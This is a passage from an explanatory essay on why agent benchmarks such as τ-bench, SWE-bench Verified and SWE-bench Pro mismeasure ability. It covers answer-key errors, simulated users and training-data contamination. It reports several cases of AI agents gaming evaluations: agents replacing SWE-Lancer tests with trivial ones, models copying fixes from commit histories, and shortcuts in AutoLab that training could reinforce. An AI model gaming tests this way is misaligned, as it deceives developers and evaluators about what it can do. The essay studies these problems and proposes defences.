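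Several repaired versions of τ-bench now exist. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a university benchmark site, reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* is a separate test with the other 26. The smaller test is less precise: at a TSR of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 19 points with 26 tasks, compared with 14 points with 50. Sierra, which maintains τ-bench, adopted many outside corrections, including Amazon's, in its *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026 according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*. Switching to a repaired version partway through a comparison can raise the TSR by more than most training runs do.

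Such error rates also occur outside customer service. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examined BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries. The researchers drew 100 examples at random and corrected 48 of them, including 41 with a faulty reference query. Because the sample was random, it suggests that roughly 31–51% of the examples in the set it came from have a faulty reference query.

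### Marking that rejects correct work

SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a bug report from an open-source project and runs hidden tests on the agent's fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, the ones that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems.

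In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required code details that weren't in the problem description. The tests for one problem import a function called get_annotation, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

If a developer trains an agent with sound tests as the reward and evaluates it on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark's over-strict tests will reject some fixes that the reward counts as correct. The TSR will then be lower than the reward, and the developer may discard a good reward function. If the reward uses the same over-strict tests, the two scores agree, but this may be partly because the agent has learned arbitrary details that the tests require.

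The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited. The audit did not cover the other 362. The faulty problems it found number 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The choice of problems also affected which faults the engineers were likely to find. Problems that a model often fails tend to have tests that reject correct fixes, while tests that accept wrong fixes are more likely to be found among the problems it passes. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which agents passed 5.2% of the problems without a correct fix, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

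*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, has a similar limitation. Its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently but got no credit for, and its creators acknowledge that they don't know the overall error rate. Correcting only those answer keys can raise that system's score but can't lower it. A developer who looks for errors only among the trained agent's failures will favour that agent in the same way. It is safer to draw tasks at random and have experts solve them without seeing the key or the agent's answer.

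OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In another, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The difference between the two counts shows that audits have errors too, and neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

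The highest pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had nevertheless reached 80.3%. By the engineers' count, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so at least 14.4% of the benchmark must have been broken tasks that the top model passed. Some of these passes can be explained by tests that check too little and let incomplete work through, but the engineers named that as the main problem in only 9.4% of the tasks. On the other broken tasks it passed, the model must have met requirements that the prompt omitted or misstated. It may have guessed them, reproduced a solution from its training data, or looked the solution up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

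### Passing without the intended ability

Some airline customers in τ-bench ask for things that the agent has to refuse, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow one. The benchmark counts these tasks as successes if the database is unchanged at the end. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that only returned empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. If a bad reward taught the GPT-4o agent to return only empty replies, its task success rate would rise by three percentage points.

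Agents could score 100% on another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, without solving a single task, because they could replace the tests with trivial ones. An untrained agent may never try this. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) audited the benchmark AutoLab and identified 24 tasks with a shortcut to the score, although several agents had solved such tasks properly. It argues that benchmark designers can't rely on agents to leave a shortcut unused. If the training environment has the same shortcut as the test, training may reinforce it after an agent finds it once by chance.

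In 19 of the 24 tasks, the cause was leftover or exposed data in the environment or a fault in the scoring process. The recommended repairs are to keep scoring files out of the agent's reach, generate new secret test inputs for every run, and repeat the audit whenever the scoring code changes. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark built in a similar way and assessed against Zhu and colleagues' checklist. A separate agent computes the score on data that the tested agent can't reach. Another agent reads every run for signs of gaming, and the researchers compared its verdicts with human judgement before relying on them.

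### Simulated users

In τ-bench and its successors, a language model also plays the customer, and the agent's success depends partly on how that model plays the role. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven simulated customers, a larger difference than the improvement in many training runs.

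They also checked whether the simulated customers followed their own instructions, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the customer had broken at least one instruction, most often by giving information before the agent asked for it. This barely affected the success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. An agent trained with such a customer could earn full reward without learning to ask for information, and a test with the same kind of customer wouldn't reveal the problem. The same risk applies to Amazon's coding agent, whose simulated user was supposed to withhold details until the agent asked.

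In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were more cooperative and gave more information at the start, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that this inflates success rates. But when they sorted the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates at each level, the average difference was 8.1 percentage points between one batch of people and another, and 9.6 points between people and GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the closest simulator in their main results, and the worst differed from people by 22 points. For success rates alone, a well-chosen simulator may be nearly as good a stand-in as a different group of people.

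Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested 18 retail tasks with participants from four countries. On the tasks where the agent had failed all five times with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues interpret this as miscalibration, but some of it probably comes from how they chose the tasks. They picked the hardest ones because all five runs had failed, and a sixth run with the same simulator would sometimes have succeeded. Their comparison between groups of people doesn't have this problem. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that a simulated customer with one way of writing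 can't reveal.

When a benchmark simulates its users, a developer should test the agent with the same user model before and after training, then repeat the test with a user model that was not used in training. If the gain disappears with the second user model, the agent has probably adapted to the specific behavior of the first.

### Test tasks seen in training

OpenAI also tested whether models had already seen SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 question three models about each problem, and for some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. On one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

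If the base model has already seen the test problems, comparing the agent before and after training removes only part of the effect on its score. Both versions have seen the problems, but training can bring out answers that a model already has in memory, which is one explanation for the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. Overlap between the developer's own training and test tasks is worse, since only the trained agent has practised on the shared tasks. SOP-Bench is public, so newer base models may have seen its cases and answers. A developer can test for this by having experts write new cases for the same procedure. If the trained agent's lead over the untrained one is much smaller on the new cases, memory probably accounts for some of the original gain.

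### Criterion and construct validity

In measurement theory, which psychologists developed to judge tests of ability, criterion validity is the degree to which a score agrees with, or predicts, an outcome already accepted as the standard. An entrance exam has criterion validity if students with higher scores later get better marks. Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended ability, which for the aircraft agent is carrying out the inspection procedure correctly on new cases.

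A rise in TSR after training is evidence of the reward's criterion validity, with the benchmark as the criterion. It is only weak evidence of construct validity, because TSR would also rise if the benchmark measured something other than the intended ability and the agent had learned to satisfy it. The evidence of criterion validity is also weaker when the reward and the TSR are scored with the same answer key. Psychologists call this problem criterion contamination. It occurs when the criterion isn't independent of the score under test, for example when teachers know students' exam results before they mark their coursework.

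Evidence for construct validity has to come from other observations. The agent should call the tools and use what they return, and its success should drop when the tool results are blank. It should also do well on another benchmark of the same ability and with real users. The grounded success rate provides a little of this evidence, since it shows at least that the agent called some of the right tools.

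A weak relationship with another measure doesn't always count against a benchmark. Zhou and colleagues found that τ-bench's pass-or-fail score was only weakly related to how people rated the quality of their conversations. That is a reason not to use the score to measure customer satisfaction. The score may still measure whether the agent follows the airline's policy, since a customer may dislike a refusal that the policy requires.

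### When a flawed evaluation is good enough

A developer could reply that an imperfect benchmark can still expose a bad reward. The case of Amazon's lenient parser supports this. The benchmark rejected forms in the wrong tag regardless of its answer key, so errors in the key couldn't have hidden the problem.

How far the reply holds depends on the size of the change. Suppose the evaluation gives a wrong verdict on at most a share e of the tasks. The measured TSR is then within e of the actual success rate both before and after training, so the measured change can be off by at most 2e. If e is 16%, a measured fall of 40 points means that actual success fell by at least 8 points, but with a measured fall of 10 points, actual success may have improved.

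By the same rule, a gain of 13 points on the aircraft forms would guarantee some real improvement on those forms only if fewer than 6.5% of the verdicts were wrong. In Schabert and Peters' step-by-step trials, Kimi K2.5 matched the aircraft key on 87% of tasks while calling at least half of the expected tools. This suggests that the key isn't wrong on many more than 13% of tasks, but it doesn't establish that the error rate is below 6.5%. Random errors would rarely approach the limit of 2e, but an agent trained on a consistent error can come much closer to it. In the example of the 100 forms, the measured change was off by 28 points out of a possible 40.

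Checking a sample of verdicts by hand can narrow the range. If an expert checks the verdicts on 50 randomly chosen tasks and finds no mistakes, the error rate is below about 6% with 95% confidence. The sample should include the trained agent's outputs, because training may have pushed the agent towards answers that the scorer wrongly accepts.

A large fault in the reward can still go undetected if it leads to behaviour that the benchmark accepts, as with the airline agent that does nothing. Before training, a developer can check for this by testing trivial agents: one that returns nothing, one that always gives the most common answer, and one that lists every possible value. If any of them scores close to the untrained agent, a rise in TSR could come from the trained agent learning the same behaviour, and the developer will have to read the successful rollouts to find out.
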